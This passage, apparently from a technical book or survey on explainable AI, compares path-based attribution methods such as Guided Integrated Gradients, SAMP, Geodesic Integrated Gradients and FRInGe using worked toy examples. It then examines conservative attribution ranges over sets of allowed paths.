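In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) tried to explain the specks that Integrated Gradients leaves on irrelevant parts of an image. They found that the gradient was typically an order of magnitude larger than the rate at which the score changed along the line. In one photograph, the score hardly changed after $\alpha=0.3$, but the gradient stayed large.

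Where the gradient is large but the score barely changes, the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the path. The credits assigned to different pixels there cancel in the sum but remain visible on the map. Each pixel's credits could still cancel along the path if the gradients at successive points had unrelated directions. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured the angles between these gradients and found that the gradients tend to point the same way, so the unwanted credit accumulates.

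The earlier function $3a^2b-3ab^2$ is the extreme case. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, its gradient is perpendicular to the path, so the output stays at 0 while the attributions reach 1 for $a$ and $-1$ for $b$.

Kapishnikov and colleagues connect the large gradients to adversarial examples. Images with very high scores and images with very low scores both lie close to any point on the line, so the score must change steeply between them. A path chosen without using the model cannot avoid these steep regions.

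### The path with the least total credit

The objective of Guided Integrated Gradients is to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{noise}}=\sum_i\int_0^1\left|\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\right|d\alpha .$$

Without the absolute value, this would be the sum of the attributions, which is the same for every path. The objective therefore can't fall below the size of the change in output, and it exceeds that only if some contributions cancel others. Finding the true minimum would require knowing the model's gradient at every possible input, so Kapishnikov and colleagues use a greedy procedure with $T$ steps:

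1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.
3. Move the selected pixels towards their final values until the remaining distance, summed over all pixels, has fallen by $1/T$ of the original distance. If they all arrive sooner, select the next 10 per cent using the same gradient.
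4. Add each pixel's partial derivative times its movement to its credit, and return to step 1.

Every pixel moves only towards its final value, so the path is monotone. It has the same length as the straight line when measured by summed pixel changes, but its Euclidean length can be up to $\sqrt n$ times as great, where $n$ is the number of features. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with one feature per pixel, that is 224 times. A long path may pass through very unrealistic images, with some pixels at full brightness and others still black.

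To limit the detour, Kapishnikov and colleagues add anchors. They divide the straight line into $K+1$ equal segments and run the procedure on each, so the path must return to the line at $K$ points. In the running example, $f=2a+b+4ab$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the procedure without anchors moves $b$ first and gives the attributions $(6,1)$. With $K$ anchors, they become

$$\left(4+\frac{2}{K+1},\;\;3-\frac{2}{K+1}\right).$$

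With one anchor, the attribution is $(5,2)$. With twenty anchors, which Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest as a reasonable default, it is about $(4.10,2.90)$, close to the straight line's $(4,3)$. The number of anchors therefore also affects how credit is divided between features.

The objective does not favor any of these answers, because $\ell_{\text{noise}}=7$ on every monotone path. Both partial derivatives are positive on the unit square and neither feature decreases on a monotone path, so no contribution is negative and the absolute value has no effect. The greedy rule alone determines the choice of $(6,1)$.

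The objective does depend on the path for $a+b-3ab$, whose output goes from 0 to $-1$. Every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ must cross the line $a=\frac13$ or the line $b=\frac13$, and the output is $\frac13$ everywhere on both lines. The output must therefore rise by at least $\frac13$ and then fall by at least $\frac43$, so the total credit is at least $\frac53$. The straight line reaches this minimum, while moving one feature completely before the other gives a total of 3.

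Even here, more than one path attains the minimum of $\frac53$. One such path raises $a$ to $\frac13$, then $b$ to 1, then $a$ the rest of the way. Its attributions are $(-1,0)$, compared with $(-0.5,-0.5)$ on the straight line, and swapping the two features' roles gives $(0,-1)$. Removing avoidable cancellation is a reasonable aim, but it does not determine which feature the fall in output should be attributed to.

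The greedy procedure can also miss a better path. For $3a^2b-3ab^2$, the two partial derivatives have equal absolute values along the diagonal. Guided Integrated Gradients moves tied features together, so it follows the straight line, with an objective value of 2 and attributions $(1,-1)$. Moving $a$ first would lower the objective to 1.5 and give $(0,0)$.

### Concentrating the credit

SAMP comes from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*. They object that existing methods scatter credit over all the pixels, and propose a concentration principle, which selects the path with the greatest variance among the attributions. If $A_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is the total change in output, the objective is to maximise

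$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\left(A_i-\frac Cd\right)^2 .$$

Under this principle, the attributions $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$ are better than $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$. Zhang and colleagues justify this preference by the clarity and sparsity of the map, which are not properties of the model. For the product $ab$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the principle selects either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The two features are interchangeable, so giving all the credit to one of them is arbitrary.

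The search covers a finite set of paths, each of which moves a fixed number $s$ of pixels to their final values at every step. With $d$ pixels and $n$ steps, there are $d!/(s!)^n$ such paths. Moving four pixels two at a time gives 6 paths, but an image has far too many paths to try them all.

Zhang and colleagues make the problem manageable by treating the credits as the steps of a Brownian motion, a process whose successive changes are independent random draws with mean zero. They then condition the process on reaching the known total $C$ after $d$ steps. Each credit now has mean $C/d$, and any two have covariance $-\sigma/d$, where $\sigma$ is the variance of one unconditioned draw. For an image with tens of thousands of pixels this covariance is tiny, so they treat the credits as nearly independent and maximise each one separately. SAMP therefore moves the $s$ pixels with the largest projected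 gain

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,(x_j^E-x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the pixel's current value and $x_j^E$ its final value.

This assumption fails to account for interactions between pixels. It describes how credits might vary over randomly chosen steps, but not how changing one pixel affects the credit another receives later. Without that effect, all paths would give the same credits and there would be no reason to search for one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how close SAMP comes to the best path.

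### Both rules on the same function

At the start of the running example, the projected gains are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Basic SAMP, which moves one feature at a time from baseline to input, therefore moves $a$ first. It credits $a$ with 2 and $b$ with 5.

| Path | Credit of $a$ | Credit of $b$ | Total absolute credit | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight line | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients ($b$ first) | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6.25 |
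| SAMP ($a$ first) | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2.25 |

The two rules rank the features oppositely. SAMP also does badly on variance, its own criterion. Its path has a variance of 2.25, while the path of Guided Integrated Gradients has 6.25, the largest that any monotone path can reach here. Because $a$ and $b$ reinforce each other, whichever moves first gets its smallest possible credit. SAMP moves the most promising feature first, so the other feature gets all the credit for the interaction.

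When features are redundant, the rule works as intended. Consider a saturating model,

$$f(a,b)=\min(2a+b,\;1.5),$$

on the same unit square. SAMP moves $a$ first, and $a$ uses up all the room below the limit, so the exact attributions on that path are $(1.5,0)$. Guided Integrated Gradients moves $b$ first and gives $(0.5,1)$, and the straight line gives $(1,0.5)$. SAMP's answer now has the greatest variance. Image classifiers saturate heavily, which may be why a rule that fails on a simple product can still produce concentrated maps of photographs.

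Myana and colleagues object that Guided Integrated Gradients discards informative signal along with the noise by steering away from large gradients. Their own method leaves the path as it is and converts the gradients at each point into smoother weights. Guided Integrated Gradients only postpones the features with large gradients, since every feature must eventually reach its final value. Whether postponement loses signal depends on whether the features reinforce or replace each other. In the running example they reinforce each other, and the postponed feature receives 6 of the 7 units. The objection is right for the saturating model, where the features replace each other. There, $a$ has twice the effect of $b$ per unit but gets half the credit, because $b$ has already used most of the available output.

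The two criteria conflict for $a+b-3ab$ because a large positive attribution next to a large negative one counts as noise under the objective of Guided Integrated Gradients but as clarity under the variance criterion. The greatest variance on a monotone path is 2.25, which requires the attributions $(1,-2)$ or $(-2,1)$. These come from the one-at-a-time paths, where the Guided Integrated Gradients objective is 3, well above its minimum of $\frac53$.

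To address the worry about blindly pursuing variance, Zhang and colleagues use a model that counts blue pixels, for which SAMP credits the right pixels. But if each pixel is one feature, this model is a sum of one-feature functions, so every path gives the same attributions. The example therefore cannot show whether the principle picks a sensible path when different paths give different attributions.

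### Step limits and momentum in SAMP

The extended version, SAMP++, adds two devices. The first is a limit $\eta$ on the summed pixel changes in a step, which is meant to protect completeness. In the saturating model above, a single full-length step for $a$ uses the gradient of 2 at the start and gives $a$ a credit of 2, although the output can only reach 1.5. Shorter steps account for the saturation because the method recomputes the gradient along the way. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in output rose as the steps got shorter, until numerical error dominated on one of the datasets.

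The limit is meant only to make the sum accurate, but it also changes the path. SAMP++ recomputes the projected gains after every short step, and a feature's gain shrinks as the feature approaches its final value. In the running example, $a$ moves alone only until $a=\frac16$, where both gains equal $\frac53$. From there, with very small steps and no momentum, the steps alternate between the two features, and the path runs straight to $(1,1)$. The area under the path is $\frac5{12}$, so the attributions are about $(3.67,3.33)$, which reverses SAMP's ranking. They are nearly equal, with a variance of 0.03, less than on the straight line.

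The second device is momentum, a standard way to keep an optimiser from getting stuck at a poor local solution. SAMP++ replaces the gradient at step $k$ with the running average

$$g^k=\lambda g^{k-1}+(1-\lambda)\nabla f(x^k),$$

and uses this average both to choose the pixels and to assign the credit. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda=0.5$. With two full-length steps in the running example, $b$ moves when its true derivative is 5 but its running average is only 3. The attributions are $(2,3)$, which add up to 5 instead of 7. Very short steps remove this error too, because the average then covers only a tiny stretch of the path.

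The complete method runs the search both from baseline to input and from input to baseline, and sums the two sets of attributions. In the running example, suppose that the backward search first removes the feature whose removal lowers the output most. That feature is $a$, which gets a credit of 6, and $b$ is removed next for a credit of 1. Adding the forward credits of $(2,5)$ gives $(8,6)$, exactly twice the attributions of the straight line. For this function, the differences between the two searches cancel, so the complete method gives the same relative attributions as the straight-line explanation that SAMP was meant to replace.

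### Shortest paths through the model's own geometry

Both greedy methods choose the next pixels from the current gradient, without considering the rest of the path. Geodesic Integrated Gradients looks for the shortest path as a whole, and Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, take the measure of length from the model being explained. (The similar-sounding *Manifold Integrated Gradients* takes it from an image generator, and trains the classifier on the generator's reconstructions.)

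Their motivating example is a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Its output is almost flat except for a steep slope at the boundary between the crescents. Points in the same crescent that are far from the boundary have almost equal outputs, and Salek and Enguehard expect them to have similar attributions. But when the straight line from the baseline runs along the steep slope, Integrated Gradients gives one coordinate a large positive attribution and the other a large negative one. The shortest paths cross the slope quickly instead, and the attributions within the crescent become nearly uniform.

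The measure of length uses the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of the model's derivatives, which for a single output is just the gradient written as a row. A small step $\delta$ has squared length

$$\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\delta=(\nabla f\cdot\delta)^2 .$$

The length of a step is therefore the change in output it causes, and the length of a path is the total rise and fall of the output along it. A step at right angles to the gradient has length zero, however far it moves the input. In the running example, the output never falls along a monotone path as it rises from 0 to 7, so every monotone path has length 7 and is a shortest path. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge this degeneracy and suggest adding $\varepsilon$ times the squared Euclidean length of each step. With a very large $\varepsilon$, the shortest path is the straight line again.

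They defend the geodesic with a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness:

$$\sum_i|A_i|=|f(x)-f(x')| .$$

The axiom rules out large positive and negative credits that cancel in the total. The paper's theorem states that, under certain smoothness conditions and if a geodesic exists, a path satisfies the axiom exactly when it is a geodesic. For length as defined above, this is false in both directions, and $3a^2b-3ab^2$ is a counterexample. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the output stays at 0, so the path has length zero and is a geodesic, but its attributions are $(1,-1)$, which violate the axiom. Moving $a$ first gives attributions of $(0,0)$, which satisfy the axiom, but the output rises to 0.75 and returns to 0, so the path has length 1.5 and is not a geodesic.

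One step of the proof wrongly assumes that a geodesic always follows the gradient. The straight line in the counterexample runs at right angles to the gradient. Paths that follow the gradient from a given baseline usually don't reach the input the user wants explained, so no such path exists for most pairs of endpoints.

The axiom is also doubtful as a requirement for every explanation. For the lender's model, $3\times\text{income}-\text{debt}$, every path from $(0,0)$ to an applicant at $(1,1)$ gives income an attribution of 3 and debt an attribution of $-1$. The absolute values add up to 4, but the score changes by only 2, so no path satisfies the axiom. The negative attribution is still correct, because the debt lowered the score. It makes sense to rule out cancellation that the path creates, but the axiom also rules out cancellation that is part of the model.

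The algorithms that compute the path use a different length. For models with few features, Salek and Enguehard sample many points, connect each to its nearest neighbours, and weight every connection by its Euclidean length times the size of the gradient along it. This weighting makes sideways steps count as long where the gradient is large, which removes the degeneracy. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route from baseline to input. Their crescent experiment used 10,000 points with 15 neighbours each.

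In the running example, the straight line has a weighted length of about 7.08, compared with 10.1 for moving $a$ first and 10.9 for moving $b$ first. No path can be shorter than 7, so the straight line is within about 1 per cent of the shortest possible length. With an ideal search, Geodesic Integrated Gradients would therefore give attributions close to $(4,3)$, whereas Guided Integrated Gradients, which is also meant to avoid large gradients, gives $(6,1)$.

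For images, no sample could fill the space between the endpoints. Salek and Enguehard instead start with points on the straight line and adjust them to reduce an energy that penalises both their distance from the line and the size of the gradient at each point. (The printed formula subtracts the gradient term, which would reward large gradients, but the text describes a penalty.) A coefficient $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The path stays straight if $\beta$ is too low and ends up far from the line if it is too high. The adjustment can also move the endpoints, so they add another penalty to hold the first and last tenths of the path in place. They describe the resulting paths as heuristic approximations to geodesics.

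These paths need not be monotone. In a photograph of black jets explained from a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the jets' black pixels no credit, while Geodesic Integrated Gradients highlights the jets. A pixel that is black at both endpoints can receive credit only if the path brightens it and later darkens it. This solves the problem of the blackbird's feathers but brings back the drawbacks of non-monotone paths, such as negative credit for a feature that has the same value at both endpoints.

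Salek and Enguehard see another advantage over paths that stay among realistic images. If a classifier relies on a misleading shortcut in its training data, a path built from the classifier's gradients is more likely to expose that reliance than a path built from the data alone, which may hide it. This is plausible for someone auditing a biased model, but they did not test it.

### A path through predictions

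The last of these searches, FRInGe (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients; Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), starts from the model's prediction for the input and moves toward a prediction that gives each of the $C$ classes probability $1/C$. It fixes neither the baseline nor the path in the space of images. Martino and Tschiatschek consider this uniform prediction a better representation of "no information" than a black image, which a network may classify confidently.

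The path between the two predictions is a geodesic under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Because the probabilities add up to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, and the geodesic is the great-circle arc between two such points. For example, the path from $(0.99,0.01)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ passes through about $(0.82,0.18)$ halfway, whereas the ordinary average is $(0.745,0.255)$. Up to scale, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one that does not change when the data are replaced by a summary that preserves all the relevant statistical information.

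FRInGe then looks for images whose predictions follow the arc. At each step, it computes the gradient $g$ of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next point on the arc, and finds a direction $v$ from

$$(G+\lambda I)\,v=g .$$

The matrix $G$ measures how strongly a small change in the image alters the whole predicted distribution, and $\lambda$ penalizes large changes to the image. Each step moves the image a short distance along $-v$. Martino and Tschiatschek limit both this distance and the change in the prediction, and average the gradients at the two ends of the step to compute the credit. They also add terms that keep the image and its changes spatially smooth, because otherwise an almost invisible speckled pattern could alter the prediction, as in an adversarial example.

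In FRInGe, the user chooses a target prediction but the search determines the final image, so the endpoint isn't known in advance, as with adversarial baselines. Suppose the lender's score is the log-odds of approval, so that a score of 0 means even odds. Without the smoothness terms, FRInGe follows the gradient to the decision boundary and ends at $(0.4,1.2)$, the baseline that Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses. The attributions are again 1.8 for income and 0.2 for debt. The uniform prediction may represent a lack of evidence for any class, but the features at this endpoint still describe an applicant on the edge of rejection.

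In practice, the search may stop far from the uniform prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek measured the remaining gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a uniform prediction over 1,000 classes and 6.9 for complete certainty. Without the limit on the distance moved, the gap averaged 0.15 for ResNet-18 but 2.4 for ResNet-50, and adding the limit tended to increase it. The geodesic between predictions has a strong mathematical justification, but the images meant to follow it depend on the limits, damping and smoothing, which Martino and Tschiatschek tuned separately for each network.

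A simpler version, FRInGe-B, merges all the classes except the explained one. The matrix $G$ then depends on a single gradient, which avoids most of the computation. Merging also discards information about which other classes gain probability, so the path can differ from the full method's.

### The axioms that each search keeps

All four methods give no credit to a feature that the model ignores, because its partial derivative is zero everywhere. The greedy paths of Guided Integrated Gradients and SAMP are also monotone, so their exact credits stay within the attribution range. The other axioms require additional conditions.

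| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Integrated Gradients | yes | no | yes, if tied features move together |
| SAMP | with short enough steps | no | not with full-length steps |
| Geodesic Integrated Gradients | if the path keeps its endpoints | not in general | if the shortest path is unique |
| FRInGe | for the image it reaches | not in general | not with spatial smoothing |

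Completeness is a property of the exact integral, and the computed sum may be far from satisfying it. For FRInGe with all its limits in place, the summed attributions differed from the change in the explained score by an average of 1 per cent for ResNet-18 and 42 per cent for ResNet-50. These errors are measured relative to the image that the search reached, so they do not include any failure to reach the uniform prediction.

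Zhang and colleagues argue that SAMP is linear because it is a path method. But the theorem they rely on concerns paths that are the same for every model, a condition that Lundstrom and colleagues state explicitly in their definitions. For $f=2a+b+4ab$ and $g=a+3b+4ab$, SAMP gives $(2,5)$ and $(5,3)$, which add up to $(7,8)$. For $f+g$, it moves $b$ first and gives $(11,4)$, so SAMP is not linear. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave the question open for Guided Integrated Gradients, but the same two functions, used earlier, show that it is not linear either.

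Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided Integrated Gradients satisfies symmetry. Sarpong and Commey state the opposite in their survey, where they also reverse the rule, describing it as moving the features with the steepest derivatives. The proof is sound because two interchangeable features with equal values have equal partial derivatives, so the rule selects both or neither, and they stay equal along the whole path. As with Adversarial Gradient Integration, this does not contradict the uniqueness of the straight line.

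However, the guarantee is fragile. For the product $ab$ with input $(1,1)$, Guided Integrated Gradients moves both features together and gives each ½. If the input is $(1,1.001)$ instead, $b$ becomes slightly larger than $a$ on the first step. The partial derivative with respect to $b$, which equals $a$, is then the smaller one, so the method moves $b$ to its final value before moving $a$ again. With very small steps, $a$ receives almost the entire output of 1.001 and $b$ almost nothing, whereas the straight line still gives them equal credit.

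With full-length steps, SAMP has to move one of two tied features first, so it gives $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ for the same product. Short steps help because the lagging feature has the larger projected gain and catches up. In Geodesic Integrated Gradients, swapping two interchangeable features turns any shortest path into another of equal length, so if there is only one shortest path, it must treat the features alike. But if a steep region blocks the diagonal, there may be one shortest path on each side of it, and the algorithm has to pick one. FRInGe's smoothness terms depend on where a pixel lies in the image, so two pixels that the model treats identically can move differently because they have different neighbours.

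## Can an attribution be made to hold for every allowed path?

Each path search returns a single set of attributions, and in the running example, $f=2a+b+4ab$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, these sets disagree about which feature matters more. A more cautious approach is to choose a set $\Gamma$ of acceptable paths and keep only the credit that a feature gets on all of them. The conservative attribution of feature $i$ is

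$$c_i=\min_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\text{credit}_i(\gamma),$$

and the attribution range runs from $c_i$ to the corresponding maximum. The same definitions work for a set of baselines.

Over all monotone paths, the credit of $a$ ranges from 2 to 6 and that of $b$ from 1 to 5. The conservative attributions are therefore 2 and 1, which account for 3 of the 7 units of output. The other 4 units come from the product term, and the choice of path alone determines how they are split between $a$ and $b$.

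When a feature's credit is negative on every allowed path, the maximum is the cautious figure. For example, a feature whose credit ranges from $-3$ to $-1$ lowers the output by at least 1 on every path. The minimum, $-3$, is the largest decrease it can be credited with on any path. Reporting both ends of the range avoids confusing the two.

### Why the minima do not add up

On any single path $\gamma$ in the set, every feature gets at least its minimum, and by completeness the credits add up to the change in output. Hence

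$$\sum_i c_i\;\le\;\sum_i\text{credit}_i(\gamma)=f(x)-f(x').$$

If the two sides are equal, every feature gets its minimum attribution on $\gamma$. Since $\gamma$ could be any path in the set, conservative attributions are complete only when all the paths give the same attributions.

Scaling up the minima to restore the total loses the guarantee. In the running example, this would give $a$ 4.67 and $b$ 2.33, but $a$ gets only 2 if it moves first, and $b$ gets only 1 if it moves first. Sharing the missing 4 units equally gives $(4,3)$, the straight-line answer, and loses the guarantee too, because both methods split the interaction in one particular way. It is more honest to list the 4 units separately, as credit that belongs to $a$ and $b$ jointly.

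Sometimes the whole output is joint credit. For the product $abc$ on paths from all zeros to all ones, whichever feature moves first gets no credit, so the minimum attribution is 0 for all three features. The minimum is also 0 for both inputs of the saturating network of Shrikumar and colleagues, because whichever input moves last gets no credit. The plain gradient at $(1,1)$ gives the same two zeros, which were a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients. A conservative attribution of zero therefore does not mean that a feature is irrelevant.

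Grouping features recovers some of this credit. The two inputs of the saturating network together get 1 on every path. In general, a group's smallest total credit is at least the sum of its members' minima, because the total does not depend on how credit for interactions within the group is divided among its members. For photographs, minima for patches would therefore lose less credit than minima for single pixels, although the map would be coarser.

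### Signs and rankings

If a feature's range lies entirely above zero, the feature gets positive credit on every allowed path. If the range extends to both sides of zero, as in $a+b-3ab$, where it runs from $-2$ to 1, the sign depends on the path, and a user cannot say whether the feature raised or lowered the output. A feature that the model ignores has a range from 0 to 0. A map that showed only guaranteed credit would leave both ignored features and features with path-dependent signs blank, so the map should mark them differently.

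One feature ranks above another on every path if its minimum exceeds the other's maximum, as the price's does in the earlier spending example. Ranges that overlap can still allow a definite ranking, since the two features may be unable to reach the overlapping values on the same path. Consider

$$f=1.5a+(a+b)(c-d),$$

with all four features rising from 0 to 1. The credit of $a$ ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 and that of $b$ from $-1$ to 1, so the ranges overlap. For $a$ to reach its minimum, $d$ must move before $c$, but for $b$ to reach its maximum, $c$ must move before $d$. On every monotone path, $a$ gets at least 0.5 more than $b$. The exact test is therefore whether the smallest value of $\text{credit}_a-\text{credit}_b$ over the set is positive.

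Comparing ranges is already exact if all features rise and every mixed partial derivative is zero or positive. A path that moves $a$ first and $b$ last then gives $a$ its minimum attribution and $b$ its maximum on the same path.

### Computing the minimum

In that same case, the minimum is the feature's effect when it moves first and the maximum is its effect when it moves last, as shown earlier. Computing all the ranges takes two model evaluations per feature plus one each for the baseline and the input, or 42 for a table with 20 columns. Checking the signs of the mixed partial derivatives is harder, and a trained network will often fail the check.

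Another option is to sample orders at random. *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes estimating the Shapley value this way, by drawing random orders, recording how much the output changes when the feature moves, and averaging the results. One could keep the smallest result instead of the average. But the smallest result in a sample can never be lower than the true minimum, so it tends to overestimate that minimum, whereas a sampled average can err in either direction.

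The error can be hard to detect. Suppose that one of 20 features gets its minimum credit only when ten particular features move before it and the other nine move after it. The probability that a random order meets this condition is about 1 in 1.85 million, so a sample of 10,000 orders would include one about 0.5 per cent of the time. Even trying every order may miss the minimum. For $3a^2b-3ab^2$, $b$ gets 0 in both orders but $-1$ on the straight line. Searching over other paths has the same limitation, because the credit on any path found is only an upper bound on the minimum.

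A guarantee requires a lower bound on a feature's credit. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes such bounds as a step in proving bounds on a network's Shapley values. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, considers all the sets of features that could move before feature $i$ and computes bounds on the effect of $i$ that hold for every set. It then splits the sets by whether they contain another feature $j$, computes tighter bounds for each part, and repeats. The published result is a bound on the average effect. With a single baseline, however, the smallest lower bound across the parts would also be a lower bound on the credit of $i$ over all one-at-a-time paths.

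Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, which gives more than $10^{19}$ sets of patches. The first bounds on the Shapley values were too loose to be useful, but the algorithm had the exact values after 34 seconds because the output was the same for many of the sets. For three tables with fewer than 60 features, however, it never reached tight bounds.

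These limits do not cover curved paths. In $3a^2b-3ab^2$, moving $b$ from 0 to 1 with $a$ fixed at any value lowers the output by at most 0.75, but $b$'s attribution along the straight line is $-1$.

A bound on a feature's partial derivative also bounds its credit along every monotone path. If feature $i$ rises from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ and its partial derivative is at least $L_i$ everywhere in the box between baseline and input, its credit is at least $(x_i-x'_i)L_i$. Interval arithmetic can find a suitable $L_i$ by replacing each number in the network's calculation with an interval certain to contain it. A ReLU has a derivative of 1 if its input interval is entirely positive, 0 if it is entirely negative, and somewhere from 0 to 1 if the interval contains zero. The backward pass multiplies and adds these intervals to get limits on each partial derivative. According to *Model Guidance via Robust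 Feature Attribution* (2025), this takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

Researchers developed these bounds to verify network behaviour. In 2018, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* passed gradient intervals backwards through ReLU networks, and *RecurJac* bounded each entry of a network's Jacobian separately. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds gradients with a newer technique that replaces constant bounds with linear functions of the input, which can be tighter. If the bounds show that a partial derivative never changes sign in the box, they also determine the sign of the feature's credit on every monotone path.

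This method gives exact bounds for the saturating network, whose output we can write as $1-\max(0,\,1-a-b)$. On the unit square, the input to the ReLU lies between $-1$ and 1, so its derivative can be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds on each credit are therefore 0 and 1, which are the ends of the attribution range.

For $3a^2b-3ab^2$, the bounds are much too wide. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $6ab-3b^2$, which lies between $-3$ and 3 on the unit square. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives $-3$ to 6. The credit actually ranges from 0 to 1, because no path can stay where the derivative is most extreme while $a$ moves from 0 to 1.

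Dividing the range of $a$ into slices and bounding the derivative in each slice improves the lower limit. With the exact derivative bounds, two slices raise it from $-3$ to $-1.5$, and it approaches $-0.75$ as the slices get finer. It never reaches 0, because the calculation allows $b$ to be 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, which no monotone path can do.

With a black baseline, the box around a photograph contains every picture in which no pixel is brighter than in the original. Many ReLUs could be either on or off over such a large box, so the limits may be too wide to use. Combining the two approaches still helps, because the true minimum must lie between the derivative bound and the lowest credit on any path tried. In the running example, both equal 2 for $a$, so the minimum is 2.

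### How the allowed set changes the answer

A minimum depends on what the user allows, as the running example shows.

| Allowed paths | Range of $a$ | Range of $b$ | Sum of minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight line from (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| monotone paths from (0, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) | 3 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 5 |
| all monotone paths from (0, 0) | 2 to 6 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| straight lines from baselines with both features between 0 and 0.2 | 3.2 to 4.4 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 5.6 |
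| straight lines from any baseline in the unit square | 0 to 6 | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| all paths from (0, 0), including circuits | unlimited | unlimited | none |

In the fifth row, both minima are 0 because the baseline may have the same value of $a$ or $b$ as the input, and a feature that does not change gets no credit. Similarly, a black pixel in a photograph gets no credit with a black baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the attributions from a black baseline and a white one. Averaging halves the credit the black pixel gets with the white baseline, while taking the minimum reduces any positive credit to 0.

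A single unsuitable baseline can therefore determine the result. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared baselines on five tabular datasets with four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. They replaced the highest-ranked features with noise and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best in every case. Baselines that used uniformly random values or the most distant data point often produced rankings little better than chance. Adding such a baseline to the set for safety could remove credit that every sensible baseline supports.

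Knowledge about the features can narrow the set of allowed orders. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) cites a method that adapts the probabilities of different orders to an assumed causal structure. In the spending example, if the firm always fixes the amount before it negotiates the price, three of the six orders remain. Over these, the amount's credit ranges from 1 to 1.5, the exchange rate's from 2 to 30 and the price's from 55 to 82.5. These ranges no longer overlap, so all three features have a definite rank, whereas the full set of orders showed only that the price ranked first.

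Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution is free of assumptions and that users should report the reference and the path with every map. Users should do the same for a conservative attribution, because whether it holds depends on which paths are allowed. The statement that $a$ contributed at least 2 is true if the allowed paths are the monotone paths from $(0,0)$, but false if they are the straight lines from every baseline in the square.

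### Averages over paths and baselines

Averaging over paths is the more common response to path dependence, and it keeps completeness when all the paths share the same endpoints. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the Weber set, which contains every attribution obtained by averaging over feature orders with some choice of probabilities. Equal probabilities give the Shapley value. In the running example, the Weber set is the line segment from $(2,5)$ to $(6,1)$. The conservative attributions $(2,1)$ are not on this segment, so no average over orders can produce them.

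They consider completeness the one essential property of an attribution, because it ties the numbers to the quantity the user wants to explain. They also think the choice of average matters less than deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. The running example makes the second point doubtful, since different averages over the same two orders can reverse the ranking. But they have a good reason for wanting completeness, because a user who has to account for all 86 units of extra spending can't do so with minima that add up to 47.

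Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, averages over baselines. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, write it as

$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z,t}\left[(x_i-z_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(z+t(x-z)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where $z$ is a baseline drawn at random from a background dataset and $t$ is a random position on the line from $z$ to $x$. The attributions add up to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baselines. In the running example, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives $(4,3)$ and the baseline $(1,0)$ gives $(0,5)$. If both are equally likely, Expected Gradients gives $(2,4)$. This ranks $b$ first and does not show that one of the two baselines ranks $a$ first.

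Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients draws its baselines from the straight line itself. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, prove that averaging over these baselines is the same as weighting the gradients on the original line. If $G(\alpha)$ is the probability that the random baseline lies before position $\alpha$, the attribution is

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

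When every position is equally likely, $G(\alpha)=\alpha$. The formula removes the need for random sampling, so the method takes no more computation than Integrated Gradients. In the running example, it gives about $(2.33,1.83)$. The sum is 4.17, the final output of 7 minus the average output of 2.83 along the line.

These figures are close to the conservative attributions of 2 and 1, but only by coincidence. For the linear model $2a$, every path from 0 to 1 attributes 2 to $a$, while Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients attributes 1. Its attributions can therefore lie outside the range for the original baseline.

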